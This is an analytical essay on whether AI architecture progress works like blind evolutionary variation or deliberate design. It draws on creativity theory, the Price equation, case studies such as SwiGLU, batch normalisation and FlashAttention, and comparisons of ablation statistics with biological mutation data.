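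Variation is blind when it is produced without knowledge of which options will succeed. Many readers took "blind" to mean random, but blind variation can also be orderly. Suppose an engineer doesn't know which learning rate (the size of each training step) will work best and tries 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in turn. These trials are blind, but their order is fixed. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, concedes that his own earlier work added to the confusion by equating the two words and by calling the theory Darwinian. Campbell had not cited Darwin, and the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar theory in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*.

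Biologists use a stricter definition of blindness, which Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and B. Mutation is directed if A turns into B more often than B into A, and this happens because B is fitter. If the imbalance has another cause, such as the gene's chemistry, mutation is still undirected. Ultraviolet light, for example, raises mutation rates without favouring helpful mutations.

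Kronfeldner argues that by this standard scientists' ideas are not blind. Her example is August Kekulé, the chemist who proposed that the benzene molecule forms a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him both think of the ring and judge whether the idea was good. Kronfeldner calls this overlap "coupling". Biological evolution has no coupling, because what makes a mutation useful doesn't affect whether it occurs. Complete coupling would make selection unnecessary, since every new idea would be right the first time.

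In 1974 Campbell explained that by "blind" he meant "unjustified", so an idea is blind if the thinker doesn't know in advance whether it is worthwhile. Even an expert's good guess is blind in this sense. Biologists call variation blind only when there is no coupling, while Campbell's later definition covers everything short of complete coupling. Most human invention lies in between, so it is blind by Campbell's definition but directed by the biologists'. Kronfeldner concludes that the two camps agree on most of the facts and are arguing over what the word means. That seems right, and it is more useful to ask how much foresight went into a particular change.

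### Guided variation

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution, called the middle of this scale guided variation. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes it as a process in which a person learns something from others, changes it in a consistent direction by reasoning or by trial and error, and passes on the changed version. The population improves because its members improve what they have learned. In what Boyd and Richerson called direct bias, people instead compare the variants in circulation and adopt the one they judge best, without altering it. Acerbi and Mesoudi count direct bias as a form of selection, but not guided variation.

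Unlike guided variation, selection requires variety. If every laboratory used the same optimiser, selection would have no effect, but each laboratory could still improve its own copy. If laboratories used ten different optimisers and nobody knew how to improve any of them, the best could still spread through selection.

*Culture without copying or selection* distinguishes guided variation from other biased changes, since changes can consistently go in one direction without being improvements. For example, people who rebuild a method from a vague paper may fill the gaps with their software's default settings. That pushes all the copies the same way, whether or not the defaults are better.

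*Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) rejects both the view that cultural variation is blind and the view that directed variation rules out cultural evolution. Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection also don't require variants to come from a particular source. AI progress can therefore be an evolutionary process even when researchers use foresight, though their foresight affects how much of the progress selection has to explain.

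### Prediction as a test of design

A practical test of design is whether the maker could have predicted the result before running the trial. To measure this, Simonton gives each idea three values between 0 and 1: *p* for how readily it comes to mind, *u* for how useful it is, and *v* for how much the person already knew about its usefulness. The idea's blindness is 1 − *v*. When someone solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula, *v* is 1 because they know the formula always works. When James Watson was fitting together models of DNA's four bases, he knew that one of four possible pairings had to be right but not which, so *v* was about 0.25 for each.

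Simonton also defines the creativity of an idea as (1 − *p*)*u*(1 − *v*), which is zero whenever the maker knew the outcome. Creative ideas are therefore at least partly blind by definition, so the formula can't show that inventors work blindly. The value of *v* alone is more useful, because in engineering we can estimate it from predictions that people record in advance.

The estimate has to allow for how often changes succeed anyway. If only 10 per cent of changes help, someone who predicts failure every time will be right 90 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the system. It is better to take the changes an engineer expects to help and measure what share of them do. If 60 per cent of those changes help, compared with 10 per cent of changes in general, she has considerable foresight.

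Published papers rarely provide such records. Authors usually write their explanations after seeing the results, so these explanations are weak evidence of foresight. Even a correct prediction can be what Simonton calls a lucky guess, where the method works but not for the reason its maker had in mind. A theory is more credible if it also correctly predicts how large the gain will be or when the method will fail.

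Foresight is also possible without theory. A laboratory can extend a scaling curve to predict the error of a much larger model, even if no one knows why the curve has its shape. This passes the test, but the foresight is narrow, because the curve describes larger versions of a known design and doesn't help in choosing a new component.

### The Price equation

A separate question is how much of a field's improvement comes from copying the better methods, and how much from changing methods as people copy them. George Price, an American chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found an equation that splits any change in an average into these two parts. For a group of methods, let *z* be a method's score, *w* its number of descendants, and Δ*z* the difference between its descendants' average score and its own. Then

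change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *w̄* is the average number of descendants and E is the average over all parents. Cov, the covariance, is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive if higher-scoring methods tend to have more descendants. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

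Suppose that four methods score 50, 60, 70 and 80, and that every descendant scores 3 points more than its parent.

| Parent's score | Number of descendants | Descendants' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | None |
| 60 | 1 | 63 |
| 70 | 1 | 73 |
| 80 | 2 | 83 and 83 |

The parents have an average score of 65 points and an average of one descendant each. Multiplying each parent's score by its number of descendants gives 0, 60, 70 and 160, which average 72.5. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 × 65, leaves a covariance of 7.5, the contribution of selection. The average of *w*Δ*z* is (0 + 3 + 3 + 6)/4 = 3, the contribution of directed change. Together they raise the mean by 10.5 points to 75.5, which is also the average of the four descendants' scores.

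The equation is true by definition, so it makes no predictions. Critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to be told exactly that. The equation defines selection, which makes it possible to measure how much has occurred.

This matters because we can't tell what caused a trend from the trend alone. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers of the previous generation. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot some of the difficult passages. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs still became simpler. The three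 graphs of average complexity look almost identical, although selection favoured simplicity in the first version, was absent in the second and opposed simplicity in the third.

A rising curve of benchmark scores is ambiguous in the same way. Selection can also be strong while the average falls. If careless copying lowered each descendant's score in the example by 8 points, selection would still add 7.5 points, but the mean would drop from 65 to 64.5.

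Nettle would call a process "Darwinian" only when selection accounts for much of the good design it produces. When the improvement comes through transmission, the process is closer to the one proposed by Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought organisms changed in the directions they needed.

But the transmission term can include the results of trial and error, so it does not measure design. Suppose each author in the example tried four alterations, which changed the parent's score by −3, 0, 0 and +3 points, and published only the best one. Among published methods, this appears as a directed change of 3 points. If we count every attempt, the average change was zero, and the whole gain came from selection inside the laboratory. Price's equation can separate choice among published methods from what happened before publication, but to tell whether that earlier work was reasoning or trial and error,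 we still need to know what the authors could predict.

### Gated activations and divine benevolence

The best-known example of success without an explanation is the family of gated activations that includes SwiGLU. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared ordinary feed-forward blocks with gated ones, which multiply two versions of the input together. A gated block needs three tables of weights instead of two, so Shazeer narrowed the gated blocks from 3,072 numbers to 2,048 to keep size and computation equal. Each model learned to fill in missing stretches of text. The scores below are log-perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

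| Curve | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| Sigmoid | Not tested | 1.663 |
| None | Not tested | 1.648 |

Every gated version, including the one with no curve, beat every ungated version. The choice of curve mattered less. Swish was the worst of the three curves without a gate and the second best with one, but the gaps between curves ranked next to each other were about as small as the variation between repeated runs. In shorter tests, that variation had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, SwiGLU averaged 74.56 and ReLU averaged 72.76. The two scored nearly the same on a question-answering test.

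Shazeer offered no explanation, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." He was joking, but he was also being unusually frank about what he knew. His trials were blind in that he didn't know which curve would win, and he went through the options systematically, like the engineer with the list of learning rates. His decision to try gates was better informed, because gated units had already worked in a 2016 language model. The work as a whole therefore belongs somewhere in the middle of the scale.

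The result held up in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), where the plain Transformer and a version with Swish both finished with an error of 1.865, while the gated version of GELU reached 1.807. SwiGLU then spread to the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families of language models, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), which tests whether one feature of SwiGLU's curve is needed. By then engineers could predict that a gate would probably help a Transformer, but they could not say why.

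Six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offered a possible reason. It analysed two-layer networks, which learn some patterns in their data much faster than others. The ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest is called the condition number, κ. In the worst case, the remaining error is multiplied by 1 − 1/κ at each step, so cutting it to 1 per cent of its starting value takes about 4,600 steps if κ is 1,000 and about 460 if κ is 100.

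Lyu and colleagues showed that a gate lowers κ. When a network learns from one example, its answers to other examples change too. A gate approximately multiplies this change by the similarity of the two inputs, so learning from one example affects the answers to unrelated examples less. For *n* random examples of *d* numbers each, κ grows in proportion to *n*/*d* without the gate and *n*/*d*² with it.

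If this is the main reason, gates should mostly help models learn faster. Lyu and colleagues found support for that in larger networks, where the gap between performance on training data and on new data was about the same with and without gates. Shazeer's figures also fit, since SwiGLU's lead over ReLU shrank from 0.053 after an eighth of the training to 0.041 at the end. But the proof covers a simplified network, and most of the evidence predates the theory.

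### A wrong explanation for a good method

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation in 2015, along with an explanation of why it should work. For each number inside the network, the method subtracts the average over a batch of training examples and divides by the standard deviation. Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that as the early layers change during training, the later layers have to keep adapting to a new distribution of inputs. They called this problem internal covariate shift and argued that their method reduced it. Networks with batch normalisation did train much faster.

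Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They added random noise after the normalisation layers, which brought the shifting distributions back, and the networks still trained about as well as before. They found no link between the method's benefit and a reduction in the shift, and in one sense the method might not reduce the shift at all. They proposed instead that batch normalisation smooths the relation between the weights and the error, so a training step is less likely to lead to an unexpectedly high error.

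Batch normalisation would pass the prediction test if the only criterion were whether it worked as its inventors hoped. The noise experiment is a harder test, because the original theory implied that noise should destroy the benefit. In Simonton's terms, the method was something of a lucky guess. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) agrees that the original explanation appears to be invalid, but adds that the field produces thousands of similarly vague claims every year. If so, the reason a paper gives for a method is poor evidence that the method was designed.

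Normalisation has outlasted the theory originally given for it. Batch normalisation became standard in image recognition. Transformers instead used layer normalisation, which works on one example at a time, and many later models replaced that with RMSNorm.

### Three methods that began with a theory

State-space models began with a mathematical problem. In 2020 Albert Gu, Tri Dao and colleagues asked how a memory of fixed size could best summarise a signal that keeps arriving. They approximated the past signal with a sum of standard curves, and derived the table of numbers that updates this summary at each step. In 2021 Gu and colleagues put the table into a neural network that read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. The network recognised 98 per cent of the digits with this table, which was derived from theory before the network was trained, compared with 60 per cent with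 a random table.

The approach led to the Mamba models and to some of the hybrids now in use, but the table, its most carefully derived part, has mostly disappeared. Mamba-2 replaced it with a single shrinking factor, the *a* in the equation given earlier. Researchers got a good starting point from theory, and later experiments showed that much simpler versions worked well enough.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used theory to avoid repeated trials on large models. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and a laboratory can't afford to train a very large model many times to find a better rate. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the error signal. The output of a unit that adds up *n* inputs can therefore shift by about *n* times the learning rate in one step. Keeping this shift constant requires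 a learning rate inversely proportional to the width of the layer, so a rate of 0.01 at a width of 256 becomes 0.000625 at a width of 4,096. The full theory gives similar rules for the other layers and for the starting weights.

In 2022 the group tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the training. Cerebras, a chip company, used the method for a family of language models in 2023. Other developers have predicted their settings without the theory. In early 2024, for example, DeepSeek fitted curves to the best settings of small models and extended them to larger ones.

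FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is the clearest case of design. A graphics chip has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Ordinary attention code wrote its full table of scores to the slow memory and then read it back. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one attention head has 67 million scores, which take up about 134 megabytes. The chip that Dao's team used had about 20 megabytes of fast memory. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in the fast memory, and keeps running totals so that the final result is the same. It recalculates some values instead of storing them. In one test with GPT-2, it did about 13 per cent more arithmetic than the ordinary code, but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40 and finished in 7 milliseconds instead of 42.

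Dao and colleagues predicted that FlashAttention would run faster than earlier code, despite doing more arithmetic, because it moves less data to and from memory. They designed it deliberately but built on older parts, including a 2018 method for computing softmax piece by piece. Later versions suit newer chips, and the widely used programming library PyTorch has included FlashAttention since 2023.

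Three hand-picked examples can't show how common design is, but they suggest that it works best when engineers can calculate the result beforehand. For example, they can calculate memory traffic or the size of a weight update from the program and the hardware. Nobody can yet calculate how much a new kind of layer will help a model answer questions, because that depends on what the model learns from its data. The Transformer's designers likewise could tell in advance that removing recurrence would allow more parallel computation, but they had to train the model to find out how well it translated.

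### How tinkering became easier

Kaznatcheev and Kording use developmental biology to explain why so many new systems work even though foresight about quality is so limited. They treat conference papers as generations, and in this picture a learning method draws on both the data a model trains on and the field's accumulated record of what has worked. Because of that record, methods suit the problems people actually have, although no method can be best for every possible problem.

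Kaznatcheev and Kording admit that new papers don't look like random mutations, but they point out that random changes to genes don't produce random changes to bodies either. For example, blood vessels grow in response to signals from tissue that needs oxygen. Human genes therefore don't have to specify the position of every vessel, and a mutation that enlarges a muscle doesn't require a second mutation to extend its blood supply. The biologists John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner call this facilitated variation.

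In AI, the equivalent of biological development is everything that turns a written description into a trained model, including programming, compiling and training. If two parts of this process have to match, changing either one alone breaks the system. Kaznatcheev and Kording use the biological term "deconstraint" for a mechanism that automatically adjusts one part when the other changes. In an invented example, 10 per cent of changes to a network would be useful, but each works only with a matching change elsewhere, which a researcher finds 5 per cent of the time, so 0.5 per cent of attempts succeed. If software makes the matching change automatically, the success rate rises to 10 per cent, although the researcher has learned nothing about which changes are good.

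Automatic differentiation is their most convincing case. To train a network, a program must calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. In 2002 Kording had to work out these formulas by hand and write separate code for them, and any mismatch with the code for the network could ruin the model. Twenty years later Kaznatcheev could write a few lines describing the network and its error, and PyTorch handled this calculation automatically.

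Two other deconstraints work during training. Residual connections let a researcher add layers with less risk that the error signal will fade or explode on its way back through the network. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its error signal. If a new component makes some of these signals 100 times larger, plain gradient descent takes steps 100 times as long and may wreck the model, while Adam soon returns to steps of about the usual size. Kaznatcheev and Kording also list batch normalisation. They include the Transformer because it made networks easier to spread over many chips.

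This would help explain why progress sped up without researchers becoming much better at prediction. It also fits Kronfeldner's strict definition of blindness. She distinguishes directed mutation from the effects of development, through which past selection makes some bodies more likely than others. Similarly, a researcher with PyTorch can try changes blindly and still get a working model more often than her predecessors did.

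The account is qualitative, as its authors say. They did not measure whether attempts succeeded more often after automatic differentiation spread, and they don't know exactly what passes from one paper to the next. The idea is also loose enough that almost any convenient tool could count as a deconstraint. A proper test would compare similar projects with and without a given tool, because the number of researchers and the speed of chips also grew over those years. It would also need to include failed attempts. The authors suggest studying papers that conferences rejected, but that would still miss experiments that nobody wrote up.

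Deconstraints mainly prevent breakdowns, and a model that runs is not necessarily a better model. Most of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026) brought no clear gain. Some deconstraints are also products of design. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule of calculus, so its makers knew that it would give the right answer for any network built from suitable operations. People used complete foresight about one part of the work to make blind trials easier in another.

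### Is any large program designed?

The computer scientist Edward Lee makes a broader claim about software in *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, an essay in Communications of the ACM. He was answering the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that human culture evolved but used software as an example of top-down intelligent design. Dennett cited the program that controls an elevator, in which an engineer has anticipated every situation. Lee replies that elevator controllers are unusually simple. Wikipedia, banking systems and smartphones developed through decades of revision and many failures, and programmers shaped them with languages and libraries that had survived a long competition.

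Dennett also gave the internet as an example of intelligent design. Lee points out that the US defence research agency ARPA funded only a few of its basic protocols, which followed many failed experiments. ARPA had little to do with web pages, search engines or YouTube. Lee prefers a comparison from the French philosopher Alain, which Dennett himself had quoted. Breton fishermen copied their boats from other boats, and since nobody copies a boat that has sunk, one could say that the sea shaped the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers shaped Snapchat in a similar way. He thinks programmers work partly as designers and partly as breeders, who combine and alter existing programs.

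Lee's argument is persuasive about large systems, which no one planned as a whole, but weaker about individual changes. A programmer who uses an old language and borrowed libraries may still know exactly what a new function will do, just as Dao's team knew why their attention code would be faster. Failed experiments don't show that people worked blindly either. The sea only removes bad boats, but an engineer can learn from a failure what to try next.

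A program's parts can therefore be designed even if the program as a whole is not. In DeepSeek-V4, for example, the rule that keeps the connections between layers stable came from a theory, but the feed-forward blocks use SwiGLU, whose inventor could not explain why it works.

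## Do AI architectures show the statistics of biological evolution?

Biologists have long found that most mutations with a noticeable effect harm the organism. If AI researchers could not foresee the effects of their changes, most of those changes should also do harm, whereas if they fully understood their systems, most should help. One way to compare the two processes is therefore to count how many of the researchers' changes help and how many do harm.

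In biology, the distribution of fitness effects gives the shares of new mutations that harm an organism, help it or make no difference, along with the sizes of the effects. Böndel, Kraemer and colleagues (2019) measured it in a single-celled green alga in *Inferring the distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. They started with lines that had collected mutations for about 1,000 generations under conditions that gave natural selection little chance to remove them. They crossed six of these lines with an unmutated ancestor to produce 1,526 new lines, each with a different combination of about half of its mutated parent's mutations. They then used growth rates to estimate the distribution of the effects of 386 mutations. Most effects were tiny. Of the mutations that changed growth by more than 1 per cent, about one in six was helpful.

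*Assessing the Evolutionary Impact of Amino Acid Mutations in the Human Genome* contrasts this direct method with an indirect one, which infers the effects of mutations from genetic differences within a population or between species. Harmful variants stay rare because their carriers leave fewer descendants, so their rarity indicates how harmful they are. The most harmful mutations hardly ever appear in a sample, and Charmouh, Bocedi and Hartfield (2023), in *Inferring the distributions of fitness effects and proportions of strongly deleterious mutations*, warn that such data may contain very little information about them.

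Biologists often summarise the harmful effects with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve whose shape depends on a value called β. When β is low, most effects are close to zero and a few are very large. If β is 0.2, about half of the harmful mutations have less than a tenth of the average effect. If β is 0.65, only about 18 per cent do.

### Spiro's 935 ablations

Spiro treats each published architecture as an organism and each ablation as a mutation. He collected 935 ablations from 161 papers published between 2014 and 2024. He gathered 140 by hand from well-known papers and used a language model, Claude Sonnet, to extract the other 795. For each ablation, he divided the change in score by the full system's score. He bases his main comparison on the 568 ablations that removed a component completely.

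| | Harmful | Neutral | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI components removed | 68% | 19% | 13% |
| Bacteriophage φ6 (a virus of bacteria) | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Vesicular stomatitis virus | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| Baker's yeast | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Fruit fly | 52% | 45% | 3% |
| One gene of *E. coli* | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| House mouse | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Green alga | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Human | 55% | 40% | 5% |

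AI architectures most resemble the two viruses in these shares, but the shape of their whole distribution is closest to those of fruit flies and yeast. The AI distribution leans towards harm and has heavy tails, meaning that extreme results are more common than in a bell curve. A Student's t-distribution, which also has heavy tails, fits it far better than a bell curve.

Spiro explains the resemblance with a fitness landscape, an imaginary map where each point is a possible design and its height is how well that design performs. He concludes that the shape of the landscape determines the pattern, whether random mutation or engineers do the searching. In his view, the AI experimenter is a "sighted mutagen" whose foresight changes only the share of modifications that help. He puts that share at 1 to 6 per cent in biology (3 to 5 in his table) and 13 per cent in AI.

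### What a removal can measure

Running an ablation is quite different from proposing something new. An ablation starts from a finished system, after its developers have already thrown out many parts that didn't work. The experimenter usually removes a part to show that it was worth including, and so expects the score to fall.

It also reverses the meaning of the 13 per cent. If designers had perfect foresight and kept a part only if it improved the score, the share of helpful removals would be zero. The more mistakes they made, the more removals would help. A high share of helpful removals is therefore a sign of poor foresight, or of parts that are no longer useful, and not of the advantage of directed search.

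There is some doubt about the 13 per cent figure. None of the 140 hand-collected ablations helped, whereas 15.3 per cent of the machine-extracted ones did. Spiro replies that he collected only removals by hand, while the language model also picked up substitutions that improved performance, so the machine-extracted data are less biased. But the gap remains among removals alone. About 74 of the 568 removals helped, and all of these must be among the 428 that the model extracted, a rate of about 17 per cent against zero for the hand-collected ones. Famous papers may contain fewer useless parts. The model may also have misread some results, for example by taking a lower error rate for a worse score. Settling this would require checking those 74 entries against the original papers.

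Random variation also matters. Spiro gives no cut-off for calling a change neutral. If somebody removes a part that does nothing and trains each version once, the score will rise about half the time, and without a cut-off the removal then counts as helpful. Even a careful comparison can go wrong. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment that removed some position-related terms from attention. Both versions used the same random seed, but 53 of the 140 blocks of weights they shared started with different values because the program drew its random numbers in a different order. The experiment tested whether the removal changed the benefit of one kind of training data over another. The estimated change was −0.69 at first, but +0.07, no different from zero, after the experimenters matched the starting values. The reduced network still performed worse overall.

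The heavy tails may come partly from Spiro's method. If accuracy falls from 90 to 89 per cent, the relative change is 1.1 per cent. If the same result is reported as an error rate rising from 10 to 11 per cent, the relative change is 10 per cent. Spiro's data mix many such measures from 161 papers, and mixing bell curves of different widths in the right proportions produces a Student's t-distribution. The pooled data could therefore have heavy tails even if each paper's effects followed an ordinary bell curve, though this wouldn't explain why they skew towards harm.

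### The biological side of the comparison

Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the eight organisms, the stomatitis virus and *E. coli*. For the others, he generated artificial samples from published summaries, such as the share of harmful mutations and the value of β. The close match with fruit flies and yeast is therefore between AI data and these artificial samples. Spiro acknowledges this and bases his main conclusions on the shares and β.

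The shares are also uncertain. His source for the green alga is the 2019 experiment by Böndel and colleagues. His 5 per cent for helpful mutations is close to the 4.8 per cent estimated with one of their simpler models, but the same model gave only 7.1 per cent for harmful mutations, compared with his 45 per cent. Two models that fitted the data much better gave helpful shares of 48 and 84 per cent, and most of those helpful mutations had very small effects.

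This surprised the group enough that they tried again with another strain. Böndel, Samuels and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, let mixed populations compete for about 60 generations and tracked 254 mutations. As many mutations became more common as became rarer, and the changes were similar in repeated runs, which suggests they were due to selection rather than chance. By contrast, Koufopanou, Lomas and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Fitness Effects of New Mutations in the Wild Yeast*, found no evidence of helpful mutations, perhaps because the species is already well adapted to an undemanding way of life.

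Biological estimates of the share of mutations that are helpful range from nearly zero to 84 per cent, depending on the species, the environment and the method. An AI figure of 13 per cent falls well inside that range. Some indirect studies assume from the start that helpful mutations are too rare to matter. *Contributions of Protein-Coding and Regulatory Change to Adaptive Molecular Evolution*, a study of wild mice, makes this assumption when it fits its curve.

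The same mouse study found values of β below 0.19 for every kind of DNA it examined, and the alga's β was about 0.3. Spiro's value for AI is 0.65, with a margin of error from 0.59 to 0.72. This value is slightly above the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6 that he says it lies within, and well above the 0.2 to 0.4 he lists for humans, mice and flies.

### A ceiling on new architectures

Spiro's second body of evidence is a catalogue of 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024. Their running total follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. If *N* is the total so far, growth per year is

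*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

where *r* is the early growth rate and *K* the ceiling. Spiro estimates *K* at about 142. At 125 architectures the factor in brackets is only 0.12, so he expects few new ones and smaller bursts than those of 2017, when 16 appeared, and 2021, when 19 did.

The fit is very close (*R*² = 0.994), but running totals nearly always give close fits because they can only go up. They also include architectures no one uses any more, whereas the logistic curves of palaeontology usually describe how many groups were alive at one time. And the most recent designs have had less time to become well known, so a catalogue of names tends to flatten at the end even if the field isn't slowing down. A ceiling of 142 leaves room for only 17 more architectures. Whether the hybrid models of 2025 and 2026 have already reached that number depends on what counts as a new architecture, and a different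 rule would give a different ceiling.

Spiro also sees punctuated equilibrium in AI architectures, the pattern in which long quiet periods alternate with bursts of new species. He measures it by dividing the standard deviation of the yearly numbers by their average. This gives 0.53 for AI, 0.79 for the early trilobites and 2.19 for mammals after the dinosaurs died out. The AI figure is lower than both of the others, although Spiro describes it as falling between them. Growth without bursts could also produce a similar figure. If the number of new architectures had climbed in equal steps from 1 in 2012 to 18 in 2024, the measure would be about 0.56.

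He compares the decline of recurrent networks, whose last new variant he dates to 2015, to a mass extinction that cleared the way for the Transformer. Unlike an extinct species, recurrence has since returned, in models such as Kimi K3.

### Inventions made more than once

In convergent evolution, unrelated species evolve similar traits, as vertebrates and octopuses did with the camera-like eye. Spiro lists 14 features of AI architectures that different research groups working on different applications invented three to five times. He counts five inventions each for attention, normalisation, gating, position encoding and contrastive learning (training a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones). If the inventions must come from different fields and share no authors, attention, normalisation and gating still have four each.

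Octopuses and vertebrates evolved their eyes independently, but AI researchers read each other's papers, and a rule about shared authors doesn't rule out that influence. For example, Jimmy Ba and his co-authors presented layer normalisation in 2016 as an adaptation of batch normalisation, which had come from image recognition the year before. Spiro accepts the problem and says that his counts are upper limits. We can't tell how far below them the true numbers are without dates and evidence of what each group knew.

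He also calculates that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology, counting some 20 research groups in AI and millions of species in biology. One million divided by 20 is 50,000, so this figure mostly reflects how many more species there are than research groups.

### Landscape or modularity

Spiro himself objects that the curve might be typical of any machine made of parts. Removing random parts from a Boeing 737 would usually do harm and would occasionally be disastrous, although nobody thinks the aircraft evolved by mutation. Programmers who deliberately insert errors into software to check their tests find a similar pattern.

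He concedes that the curve alone could reflect only modularity, but argues that modularity wouldn't also predict a β in the biological range, a steady decline in harm from large changes to small ones, logistic growth and convergence. However, β is outside the range he gives, and the growth and convergence results have the weaknesses already described. The decline in harm is also not steady. Replacements should have been less harmful than removals, but 72 per cent of them did harm, compared with 68 per cent of removals. Only the small adjustments, at 51 per cent, fit the expected order.

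Simulations also suggest that the skew towards harmful effects that Spiro emphasises is easy to produce, since it can appear in two quite different landscapes. *The distribution of fitness effects during adaptive walks* compared a model in which the effects of genes add up with one in which the genes form a small network. Both gave distributions skewed strongly towards harmful effects, though the network also had a second cluster of mutations that cut fitness by about 11 per cent.

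The more basic problem is that his conclusion, if true, would make these statistics useless for telling evolution from design. Once a system works well, most changes make it worse, however it was developed. Removing parts from a machine that an engineer worked out on paper would give similar results to removing parts from one found through a thousand blind trials. The pattern shows that published architectures are well adjusted, but it gives almost no information about how people adjusted them.

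The share of newly proposed changes that do harm clearly depends on who or what proposes them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI systems suggested changes to the same set of training recipes. 70.4 per cent of one system's suggestions did harm, compared with 29.6 per cent of another's after it had seen 300 earlier results.

### Re-testing published improvements

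Adding new ideas one at a time to the same starting system is a better way to find out how often they work. Sharan Narang and colleagues did this in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*. Their baseline was a Transformer with 223 million weights, trained on about 34 billion tokens. They kept the training settings fixed for nearly every variant and, with a few exceptions, held either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly constant. They tested each model on language understanding, summarising and question answering, and trained it separately to translate.

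The baseline finished with an error of 1.838. Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 finished lower, one finished level and 35 finished higher. At least one of the 35 was not a failed improvement, because its inventors wanted to save memory. It reuses the same weights in every layer, which shrinks the model to 65 million weights. Only eight of the 15 successful variants lowered the error by more than 0.02. Five of these were gated activation functions, and the other three added many more weights, though each token used only some of them.

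Narang and colleagues had expected more successes, so they checked their own work for mistakes. They asked the inventors of 12 methods to review the new code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. To test whether the fixed settings were to blame, they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and the best reached an error of 2.265, worse than the baseline's 2.182 at the same stage. They concluded that many modifications probably don't carry over from one code base and task to another. Several of the methods that did work had originated in the code base they were using, which supports this explanation.

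The 2026 re-test by Zhao and colleagues used larger models and newer changes, and found a similar result. Of the nineteen changes, six scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. If all nineteen changes were useless, there would still be a 62 per cent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the threshold by 19, and only two of the six gains and five of the six losses remained significant.

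That rule guards against false successes but can miss small real ones. Seven changes that had scored above the baseline, some only slightly, also ran to completion in a model with 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the baseline again. This suggests that more than two of them were useful. However, the baseline was run only once at this size, and if that run was unusually poor, all seven would look good. Their ranking also changed a lot, and the seventh-best at the smaller size came first at the larger.

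Leading laboratories now use two of the parts that failed. Attention Residuals, from Moonshot's Kimi K3, lowered the average score from 0.483 to 0.422. Hyper-connections lowered it to 0.463, and training with them then broke down at 3 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues had tested a simplified version of hyper-connections because their shared code could not accommodate the full one, and DeepSeek had also met instability before it added its constraint. Moonshot's models are far larger than those tested and use mixtures of experts. A change can evidently harm one system and help another, so no single re-test can establish its true value. Biologists have the same problem with mutations that help only in certain environments.

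How harmful a change appears also depends on the score used. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid curve in the attention layers raised the error in predicting text by only 2.4 per cent, but lowered the average score on the twelve tests from 0.483 to 0.322.

The two re-tests suggest that between a tenth and a third of published changes succeed. Nearly all the changes in the second re-test had already worked for their inventors, who were therefore poor at predicting what would work for other people. The success rate for ideas in general is probably lower, since most ideas that fail at the first attempt are never published. These rates are much closer to what one would expect from trial and error than from design, at least for architectures.

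### Optimisers and weak baselines

The result for optimisers is milder. Inventors of new optimisers have often claimed that their methods train a language model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned each one separately, including AdamW, and measured speed by how many tokens it needed to reach the same error.

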